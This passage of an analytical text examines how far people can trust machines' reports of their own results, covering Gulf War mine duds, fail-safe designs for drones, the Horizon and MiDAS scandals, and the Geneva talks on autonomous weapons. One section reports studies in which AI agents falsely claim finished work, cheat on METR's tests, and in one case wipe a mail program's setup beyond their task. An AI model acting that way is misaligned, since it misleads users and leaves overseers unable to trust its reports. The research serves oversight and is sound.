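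The objection about RAAM mines is sound, because that count can't be right unless American forces fired more of these mines than they recorded. But excluding both types of artillery mine still leaves 1,046 Gators in the count, about 90 times as many as the Pentagon's rate implies for the whole war. Kuwait paid CMS by area cleared rather than per item found, so the company had no obvious reason to inflate the number.

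The Pentagon's rate and CMS's count may measure different things, because the Pentagon reported how many mines stayed live, while CMS counted everything on the ground. In tests of Gators, 3 percent of the anti-tank mines and 5 percent of the anti-personnel mines that survived the landing failed to arm. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators used in the war would never have armed, more than enough to account for the 1,046. A test of Volcano, another American mine system, produced 24 duds that had not armed and only one that could still explode. If the mines in Kuwait had the same mix, about 80 of the 1,977 were dangerous, though a single hazardous dud is a weak basis for an estimate.

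CMS's staff could not make this distinction in the field, and they treated all the mines as hazardous. Some also believed they had seen Gators explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. If they were right, a mine can be dangerous long after its battery should have died.

The failure rate in the Army's field manual is closer to the company's count than to the Pentagon's claim. The 1998 edition, which GAO quotes, says that 2 to 5 percent of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct. At that rate, about 2,400 to 5,900 of the mines used in the Gulf War would have failed. Army manuals also warn that these mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces, so a proving-ground result may not hold in Kuwait. For a similar reason, Patriot's success in engineering tests before the war was a poor guide to its performance in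 combat.

The manual tells soldiers to treat any mine they find after its self-destruct time as unexploded ordnance. For Gators, disposal teams wait 22 days, about one and a half times the longest timer setting. Then they normally blow up the mine where it lies, from a distance, so they don't need to find out whether it was live.

Troops who did not know about a minefield could not take such precautions, and the mines' timers were of little use to them because they didn't know when the timers had started or how long they ran. According to an Army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. During the ground offensive, American units found themselves manoeuvring through the mines.

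### US policy and the mines near Shiraz

In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Pentagon's existing rules on anti-personnel mines, after President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's policy. Hegseth's interim policy lets U.S. forces use mines anywhere in the world if a regional commander approves (Department of War, 2025). Every activated mine must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up self-deactivation feature. The policy is stricter than the protocol in applying this requirement to anti-vehicle mines, but it sets no maximum failure rate for them. It also requires the services to keep testing the reliability of their stockpiled mines. These tests could reveal ageing batteries, but not how the mines behave in sand.

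Much of the wording comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). When the Pentagon announced that earlier policy, officials put the chance of an anti-personnel mine staying active beyond its set period at 6 in 1 million, according to The Washington Times (2020). The protocol allows a rate about 170 times higher. But going by the Army's manual, far more mines than the officials' figure suggests would remain on the ground in an unknown condition.

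In late March 2026, during the war with Iran, images appeared to show American anti-tank mines in a village near Shiraz. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that three weapons experts told Bellingcat, an open-source research group, that they were BLU-91/B mines from the Gator system. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Gators. CBS could not verify the images, and Central Command declined to comment. OSMP (2026), a database of munitions images, notes that one mine has a square adaptor, which indicates that it came from an air-dropped cluster bomb. A Canadian journalist told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had seen four of the mines while touring the village with Iranian government representatives.

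In its annual report that November, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines wrote that US forces "may have used" Gator anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). A summary of the report, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), does not list the United States among the countries that used anti-personnel mines. The Philadelphia Inquirer found no sign of anti-personnel mines in the images, although the dispensers often hold both types. American use of anti-tank mines is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

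The report also counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2025, the highest total in five years, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That total covers all kinds of mines and unexploded weapons, so it does not show how much timers reduce the harm.

Iranian state media said the devices near Shiraz had killed several people and some had exploded after being handled. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that such a mine can also self-destruct hours or days after it lands, killing someone nearby who never touched it. A villager who finds one does not know its timer setting, so they cannot tell whether it is still set to detonate near a vehicle, about to self-destruct, or inactive.

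Hegseth's interim policy encourages the services to acquire area-denial weapons that a person can turn on and off remotely. Military reports after the Gulf War had called for mines like this, so that commanders could open lanes for their own troops. But a soldier about to walk down one of these lanes would want to know that every mine in it had turned off. A crew needs the same assurance when it calls off a weapon in flight.

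### Calling off a weapon in flight

Suppose a crew has sent a loitering munition towards a military truck. Thirty seconds before impact, a bus pulls up beside the truck, and the operator presses the abort button. Four separate facts now matter:

1. The crew's equipment sent the order.
2. The weapon received it.
3. The weapon reported that it had broken off the attack.
4. Someone observed, using evidence from outside the weapon, that it had.

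An operator can easily mistake one of these for another, especially if the screen shows only the word "aborted". The crew can confirm from its own equipment that the order was sent. A genuine reply shows that the order arrived, but it may mean only that the weapon's software accepted it. The weapon may still have failed to turn away because its steering jammed or it was already too close. Patriot's kill reports in 1991 had a similar weakness.

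The weapon's reply is more useful if it includes the weapon's measured position, heading and fuse state. These measurements come from the weapon itself, so a faulty sensor could make them wrong. A second drone that films the weapon flying away from the bus provides an independent check.

If no reply comes, the weapon may never have received the abort command. It may have aborted, but jamming may have blocked its reply. Someone may have shot it down. Or it may have hit the bus and destroyed its radio in the explosion.

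The operator cannot estimate which of these is likely without knowing what the jamming affects. In an invented example, a crew sends 100 abort orders, and every weapon that receives one carries it out and sends a reply.

| What the jamming blocks | Weapons that obey | Replies that reach the crew | Silent weapons | Silent weapons that obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of orders, no replies | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
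| No orders, 30% of replies | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 30% of orders and 30% of replies | 70 | 49 | 51 | 21 |

In both of the first two rows, the crew sees 70 replies and 30 silent weapons. None of the silent weapons aborted in the first row, but all of them did in the second. A jammer near the target is more likely to produce the first pattern, because it is close to the weapon's receiver and far from the crew's.

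Repeating the order can help. If each transmission has an independent 30 percent chance of getting lost, only 2.7 percent of weapons would miss three in a row. But the bus is only thirty seconds away, and a jammer that blocks the first order will probably block the next two as well.

More acknowledgements do not remove the doubt either. If the weapon waits for the crew to confirm its reply, that confirmation can also get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. Two parties whose link may lose any message can never both be certain that they have agreed.

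### Limits that need no reply

Designers can reduce the dependence on replies by deciding in advance what a weapon will do when it receives no signal. The main options differ in what happens after the link fails:

| Design | What stops the attack | If the link fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort command | An order from the operator | The attack continues | The order may not arrive in time |
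| Continuing permission | The loss of the operator's signal | The attack stops | An enemy can stop attacks by jamming |
| Time limit | A clock in the weapon | The attack stops at the set time | The weapon is dangerous until then |
| Area limit | The weapon's estimate of its own position | The weapon stays inside the area | False navigation signals can mislead it |
| Loss of power | An empty battery or fuel tank | The weapon eventually comes down | Its explosive remains |

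An abort command gives the operator the most freedom, because the operator can use it to respond to something nobody foresaw, such as the bus. But it is also the only design in the table that fails dangerously when the link breaks. For example, an operator who saw the bus after losing contact with an early Switchblade 600 might have been unable to stop the attack.

A weapon that needs continuing permission works more like the pedal a train driver has to keep pressed. If the signal stops, the attack stops, so people near the target are safer even if nobody receives a reply from the weapon. The military objection is that an enemy with a good jammer could defeat every such weapon. Armies that face constant jamming want drones that keep operating without a link.

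Limits on time and area, which the US directive on autonomous weapons also calls for, are a compromise that lets the weapon finish its attack despite jamming, but only within a set period and a set area. The two limits work best together. A drone flying at 120 kilometres per hour can travel 20 kilometres in ten minutes, so a ten-minute limit alone lets it strike anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres. Keeping it within one kilometre of the expected target reduces this to about three square kilometres. Neither limit would protect the bus, which is inside the area and arrives before the time runs out.

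When the weapon reaches a limit, it might fly home, explode in the air, or disarm its fuse and land. Flying home may be impossible without fuel or navigation, and an explosion in the air can scatter fragments over people below. A drone that disarms and lands avoids both problems, but it leaves a warhead on the ground that may look the same whether or not the fuse disarmed. Whoever finds it is in the same position as the clearance teams in Kuwait.

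Even with a design that fails safe, the crew has to infer that the weapon is off. The reliability of that inference depends on how often the mechanism fails in real conditions. An army can learn this only by recovering and examining some of its weapons. Until then, it can add a safety margin to the waiting time, as disposal teams do with Gator mines. For example, if a drone is designed to disarm after an hour, the crew could keep people away for 90 minutes.

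Waiting longer helps if the clock runs slow, but not if the mechanism has failed altogether. Before medics or engineers work beside a drone, somebody has to find it and make it safe or destroy it, even if it has reported that it is off.

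## Civilian cases: the Horizon accounts system, Michigan's fraud software and AI agents

The British Post Office and the state of Michigan both punished people because software had wrongly reported missing money or fraud. Unlike the crew of a missile battery, they had months or years to check each report, but still accepted thousands of false ones. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks on a computer and then describe what they did, raise a related problem. Researchers have found that these AI systems often describe unfinished work as finished.

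### Shortfalls that subpostmasters could not trace

From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches entered their sales and payments into it. At the end of each accounting period, they counted their cash and stock. Horizon compared the count with its own records and reported a shortfall if the count was lower.

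A shortfall could come from theft, a typing mistake or a fault in the software. Subpostmasters could recount the cash, but Fujitsu held the full transaction logs and the list of known errors, and subpostmasters could not see them. The High Court found in March 2019 that Horizon gave them no way to dispute a shortfall on screen. To start the next accounting period, they had to pay the money or accept it as a debt, and then ring a helpline if they disagreed.

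The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as reliable and prosecuted many subpostmasters itself. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* gives a figure of over 900. Some accounts give only 700, probably because they leave out cases that other prosecutors brought.

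In December 2019, after 555 claimants had sued the Post Office, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and called the original version of the system "not remotely robust". In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

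Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the scandal, published the first volume of his final report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* quotes his conclusion that senior and junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of the scandal. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* puts compensation at more than £1.2 billion, paid to 9,100 people.

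The inquiry has not yet reported on what executives knew about the faults and when. In July 2026 the website of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still listed only the first volume. A month earlier, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest and described even that as unlikely. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend charges.

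### Who has to prove that the computer was wrong

Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly (Harris, 2025). Since then, courts have presumed that the computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. EWI, an institute for expert witnesses, notes that a defendant can shift the burden of proof back to the prosecution by showing that the software may have malfunctioned.

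Under this rule, subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault to challenge Horizon, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. As with the US Army's early count of Patriot kills, the absence of contrary evidence meant little because few people could look for it.

The presumption also relies on a system's general reliability, which doesn't show that the system worked on a particular day. Suppose software balances the accounts of 10,000 branches every month and creates a false shortfall for one account in every 10,000. It is right 99.99 percent of the time but still produces about 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts by subpostmasters cause only 12 real ones a year, about half of the suspicious shortfalls are false.

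In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the rule. Computer Weekly quotes the justice minister Sarah Sackman, who criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. But the Ministry of Justice warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works could slow trials, since a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. It wants any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. This distinction may be hard to apply to a system like Horizon, whose faults could affect the stored transactions as well as the totals.

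Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and points out that a software bug in the courts service itself had caused evidence to be lost or appear lost. In September 2026, the ministry's page for *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still listed it as a closed call for evidence with no outcome, so the presumption apparently remains in force. A lighter duty might meet the ministry's objection by requiring prosecutors to disclose the known errors and the logs for the disputed transactions, but not to prove that the whole system was sound.

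The Post Office also had little financial reason to look for errors. The earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost assumes that whoever pays for the check also bears the loss from a false report. Suppose Horizon reports a false shortfall of £5,000 and an investigation costs £500. The subpostmaster would gladly pay £500 to avoid losing £5,000, but the Post Office would be paying to learn that nobody owed it the money.

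### How MiDAS found fraud

A benefits agency that collects penalties for fraud has a similar conflict of interest. Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. During that time it also decided cases dating back to 2007. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators and that the state had "cast too big a net".

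The program looked for mismatches between claimants' records and employers' records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency often spread the wages evenly over the quarter. If someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, averaging made it look as if they had earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks and hidden the income in seven of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had averaged wages in 72 percent of the cases it had so far reversed in one part of its review.

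Claimants who later sued said the program sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. A missing reply is weak evidence of fraud if the claimant never saw the questionnaire.

### What the Michigan error rates compare

The state reviewed MiDAS's findings in stages. The first figures come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The others are from the final review, reported in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

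| Review | How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016, partial | By computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| August 2017, final | By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted 93 percent is therefore the wrong figure to compare with 44 percent. If the final review included every case from the first and kept the same verdicts, the rate for the other computer-only cases was about 74 percent.

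In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had in fact been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records can reveal an overpayment, but not whether someone lied or misunderstood a form.

Human review may not explain why the error rate was 44 percent in the cases referred to an investigator and 85 percent in the others. MiDAS started all of these cases and then referred some, and the agency did not explain how those cases were chosen. They may have included more real fraud from the start.

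If the program had instead referred cases at random, 85 of every 100 would have been false accusations and 15 correct. To bring the false share down to 44 percent, investigators would have had to clear 73 of the 85 innocent people and none of the 15 guilty ones. This is possible, but the figures don't show whether it happened, because the review covered only cases that ended in a penalty and so left out anyone an investigator cleared. The agency could have measured the effect by sending a random share of flagged cases to investigators and rechecking all of them.

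The review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. People with strong evidence may have been more likely to appeal, so the true error rates could differ from those in the table.

Many mistakes got through human review. Of the 22,589 fraud findings that went to an investigator, the agency later reversed 44 percent, or about 9,900. The agency didn't say in its announcement how long investigators spent on a case or what they looked at. If they saw only the averaged wages, they had little chance of finding the error.

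From August 2015 the state required staff to make every finding of fraud. John Philo, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases", which the state disputed. Records of how long staff spent on each case would have helped to settle the dispute, just as such records would help to show how carefully Israeli officers reviewed Lavender's suggestions. In all, the state reversed about 44,000 cases and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

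### AI agents that report unfinished work as done

In early 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in AI agents that had their own email accounts and computers. One researcher gave an agent a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually wiped the mail program's local setup and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner could still see the email on the provider's website. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which an agent's report contradicted the actual state of the system, but its aim was to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur.

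Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim when reviewing folders of documents or code. They tested 12 models and hid one to four defects in each folder. Software recorded everything the agents opened. The test was lenient, counting a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to it. A separate language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of files.

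| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Hidden defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% | 32% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 13% | 77% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 19% | 42% |
| Left files unread but reported a complete review | 409 | 36% | 58% |

The agents left at least one file unread in 68 percent of runs, although the folders fitted within each model's memory and the agents could have read everything. In 80 percent of those runs, the report misled the user about what the agent had done, either by a false claim or by omission, so more than half of all reports were misleading.

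Some of the differences in the last column reflect the task, since agents disclosed gaps most often when reviewing mathematical proofs, where the defects were also hardest to find. The column does show that an accurate report is not necessarily a sign of good work. An accurate report helps because the user knows to keep looking when the work has gaps.

Smyth and colleagues also required some agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This increased the number of complete reviews, but 83 to 100 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews did not disclose that they were incomplete. They quote Anthropic's admission that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They caution that they designed their five tasks to be demanding and that the rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

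In tests with robots, the share of failed attempts that agents reported as successes varied widely. In *RUIBench* (2026), it was 82 percent for one agent and 71 percent for another. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents wrote code to make a robot handle objects, it was 15 to 34 percent. The agents in the second test were told to judge the outcome from camera images and contact sensors before they finished, which may have helped, though the tasks and models also differed.

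A person who receives a report of success needs to know what share of such reports are false. That share depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how it reports failures. It can be calculated from the percentages in *CodeActionBench* for three set-ups, each with 75 attempts. The best set-up succeeded 55 times and reported success on 54 of those attempts. It also reported success on 3 of its 20 failures, so about 5 percent of its success reports were false (3 of 57). For the other two set-ups, which failed about half of the time, the share was about 27 percent.

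Some agents report completing a task almost regardless of whether they succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make it harder to do errands such as returning a purchase. Four of six text-based agents ended at least 99 percent of these runs by signaling that the task was complete, and 54 to 85 percent of those runs had failed. That signal is even less informative than the Patriot display in the invented example, which showed a kill less often after a miss than after a hit.

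Agents also make the opposite error, failing to report success when they have achieved it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that navigate a simulated space. One model reached its goal in 399 runs but never reported success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving.

### The developers' own figures

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent completed work about 30 percent less often than its predecessor in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. To make this estimate before release, OpenAI had the new model write new replies to past conversations and used software to label the replies.

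Smyth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 94 percent of their incomplete file reviews. The two findings are compatible because most chat requests are short, and a model can improve on its predecessor and still do badly on long, tedious tasks. The system card also describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. The script contained the expected answer and had never calculated it.

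The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover much more than false reports, so false reports did not necessarily fall by half. Anthropic writes that its Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to make false claims.

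One possible cause is training. Developers reward models for answers that graders judge successful, and a grader who sees only the final report may reward a convincing claim as much as finished work. OpenAI has given this explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3. Smyth and colleagues consider it plausible for their results but did not test it. They add that longer tasks take more effort to do, while claiming to have done them still takes little. Ukraine's drone units have a similar incentive to report more than they have done when they claim points.

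### When the score depends on what counts as success

Even researchers with the full record of an agent's actions can find it hard to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half of the time.

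METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
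| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. A tester who checked only whether the final answers passed would have reached the highest estimate. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

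### Reports in fluent prose

The fusing symbol on a Patriot console appeared under fixed conditions, so an engineer could work out how often those conditions also arose after a miss. An AI agent's statement "I reviewed all the files" has no such fixed conditions, because the agent may produce it after reading everything or only a tenth of the material. Smyth and colleagues found that false claims of a complete review were about as common whether agents had read very little of the material or nearly all of it.

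A written report can also falsely claim that something has been checked. A reader told that an equation has been "verified" may not check it, whereas a symbol for a probable kill does not imply that anyone has confirmed it. Omissions are harder still to notice, because nothing in a well-written summary of 12 documents shows that there were 15.

But a written report can be specific enough to test. If an agent lists the files it read, a user can compare the list with a log, as long as separate software keeps the log. Investigators similarly checked the Vincennes crew's report of a descending aircraft against the Aegis system's tapes.

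A second AI model could do some of this checking, depending on which evidence it receives. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), AI judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge saw only the last images that the agent had received, and it recognised 70 to 81 percent of the false success reports. The agents had therefore usually received evidence of their failure, but in most cases they had not taken another look before reporting success.

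*RUIBench* also tested whether agents report more accurately when the robot signals that an individual movement has failed. The share of failed attempts that agents reported as successes fell only from 88 to 81 percent. A robot can carry out every movement correctly and still leave the cup in the wrong place, just as a Patriot interceptor could explode on time without destroying the warhead.

### What carries over to weapons

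None of these tests involved a weapon, and a weapon's report of a hit may come from a simple sensor instead of a language model, so the percentages above are not estimates for drones or missiles. But AI agents and weapons that report on their own actions may both lack evidence of the outcome, or may not use the evidence they have.

The closest military parallel is probably office work. Armed forces already use language models to summarise documents, including in the Maven Smart System. If an officer asked an agent to check 1,000 target records for outdated intelligence, and it read only 900 but reported that all 1,000 were current, the officer would have less reason to check the remaining 100 than if no agent had been involved. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the task resembles the file reviews on which agents gave misleading reports.

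Handing a task from one system to another may also be a weak point. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers removed a tool that agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to a different system. False reports of completion rose from 6 to 64 percent, although the task was no closer to being done. A strike in which one drone attacks and another confirms the result involves a similar handover, so a commander would want to know which drone reported the target destroyed.

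The subpostmasters and benefit claimants accused on the basis of Horizon and MiDAS reports knew that they had done nothing wrong, and enough of them eventually obtained lawyers, records and a hearing to dispute those reports. In a military strike, someone killed by mistake cannot dispute the machine's report, and the attacker may have no contact with anyone else who knows that it is false.

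## What the rules ask of the human: the US directive, the Geneva text and the EU AI Act

Whether anyone checks what a weapon hit depends partly on the rules the attacker must follow. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs American autonomous weapons. In Geneva in September 2026, 128 states adopted a non-binding report that lists elements for an international instrument. The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems, though armed forces could borrow from its rules on automation bias and second opinions. None of the three appears to require an independent check of an attack's results.

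### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued its directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the United States told the Geneva group that no single level suits every situation, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

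A commander can exercise human judgment in this sense by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even if no one steers it or approves each target. A crew that sent a Harpy into a carefully chosen corridor might therefore meet the standard without knowing which radar it would hit. For the same reason, the Pentagon's reported targeting doctrine of April 2026, in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, does not necessarily conflict with the directive.

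The directive is more specific about the machine. Tests must give the department enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. A weapon without a radio link can only end the attack, because it can't receive that input. The 2012 edition applied this rule only to time, and the 2023 edition added the area.

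Trained operators must have an interface that they can readily understand, that shows the system's status, and that has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements would have helped the Vincennes crew, whose large screens did not show altitude in real time. But a status display is still the machine's own report, and a weapon in flight may not receive an order to switch a function off.

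Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects, which seems to cover Patriot. The exemption makes sense when a missile leaves no time for deliberation, but it relies on supervisors having the training that Patriot crews lacked in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

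The directive is departmental policy, so a secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, as Pete Hegseth did with the rules on landmines in December 2025. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, but sets no minimum for human control. Congress could pass a statute setting a minimum that no secretary could waive. But a statute that only repeated "appropriate levels" would make the standard harder to change but no clearer.

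### What the Geneva drafts contained

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the mines protocol, has 128 parties, who make decisions by consensus. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met for 30 days over three years and negotiated from a text that he kept revising.

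The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons are lawful. States should provide it through measures that include the following:

- A responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
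- A bar on the system significantly changing the mission's parameters without a person's involvement, including through machine learning.
- Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, or both.
- A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

States should also take measures against automation bias "as much as possible", provide understandable interfaces and train people in what the weapons can and cannot do.

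The deactivation clause would allow a weapon that nobody can call off, as long as it had a timer. The mines protocol allows this too, but it sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines. The Geneva draft gives no figures, so an army could comply with a timer that fails in one weapon in ten.

By July 2026 the chair had drafted the final report, with most of these measures in paragraph 36. In its statement to the last session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep four measures: the chain of command, the operational limits, the rule that only a person can change targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

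### What the negotiators removed

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph that told states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, shows that he did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

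More changes followed on Friday. The negotiators stopped the clock that evening and finished after midnight, so sources date the agreement to either 4 or 5 September. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

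The table compares the drafts with what the chair, delegations and Human Rights Watch have said about the adopted report.

| Clause | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | In | In | Out |
| Only a person may change the mission's parameters | In | In | Out, according to France |
| Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Out | In | Out |
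| Regard for ethical considerations | In | In | Out |
| Responsible chain of command | In | In | No reported deletion |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | In | In | No reported deletion |
| Deactivation | In | In | No reported deletion |
| Measures against automation bias | In | Measures against bias in | No reported deletion |

The last four rows are the least certain. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement and includes measures for doing so. But Panama said there that some practical guidance on this had been removed, without identifying the clauses. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another automatic transcript.

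The rule on mission parameters seems to have disappeared within hours of the adoption. Earlier on 4 September, according to a third United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that it accepted the text on the understanding that, under this rule, a weapon could still act autonomously within parameters a person had authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. A week later, France's list of the missing elements included limits on a system's power to change its mission parameters.

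Turkey's concern was reasonable, because a drone that waits for permission to dodge a missile will probably not survive. A narrower rule could have let the weapon change its route but not its targets or its area. Without such a rule, the crew's original approval is less valuable, because software might change the conditions they approved.

The four qualities in the third row had a similar history. The chair had dropped them from the rolling text by January, when Human Rights Watch asked for their return in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), calling them essential to making human control meaningful. They were back in the July draft. Some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in international humanitarian law, and the chair tried to keep them by explaining what each required. He says the adopted report still requires that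 people be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects.

Understanding a weapon's expected effects helps somewhat with authorisation. Losing the word "traceable" probably matters more for kill confirmation, because investigators need a record of what the weapon detected and did, like the one Aegis kept on the Vincennes.

The position of the word "human" also changed. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach it to both "judgment" and "control", but the chair, the United States and Turkey have since used the phrase "control and human judgment". The change may be only a matter of drafting, or it may allow a limit built into the software to count as control. Italy described the adopted concept as control that people exercise "directly or indirectly".

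### Which weapons the report covers

The adopted report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do. The chair put on record that neither what it was designed for nor its main function matters. An army therefore could not exclude a drone from the definition just by saying that it was designed for something else.

The definition distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets. In den Bosch explained that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If the system decides which objects to attack within a class, the definition covers it. The definition would cover Harpy, because its crew approves radars as a class.

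The first chapter's example of a swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks is harder to classify. The brigade picked out the formation, which suggests that the definition does not cover the attack. But if the tanks have scattered among other vehicles, the drones have to work out which ones belonged to the formation. The chair's explanation does not settle how long a group remains "specific" after a person last saw it.

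### New limits or existing law

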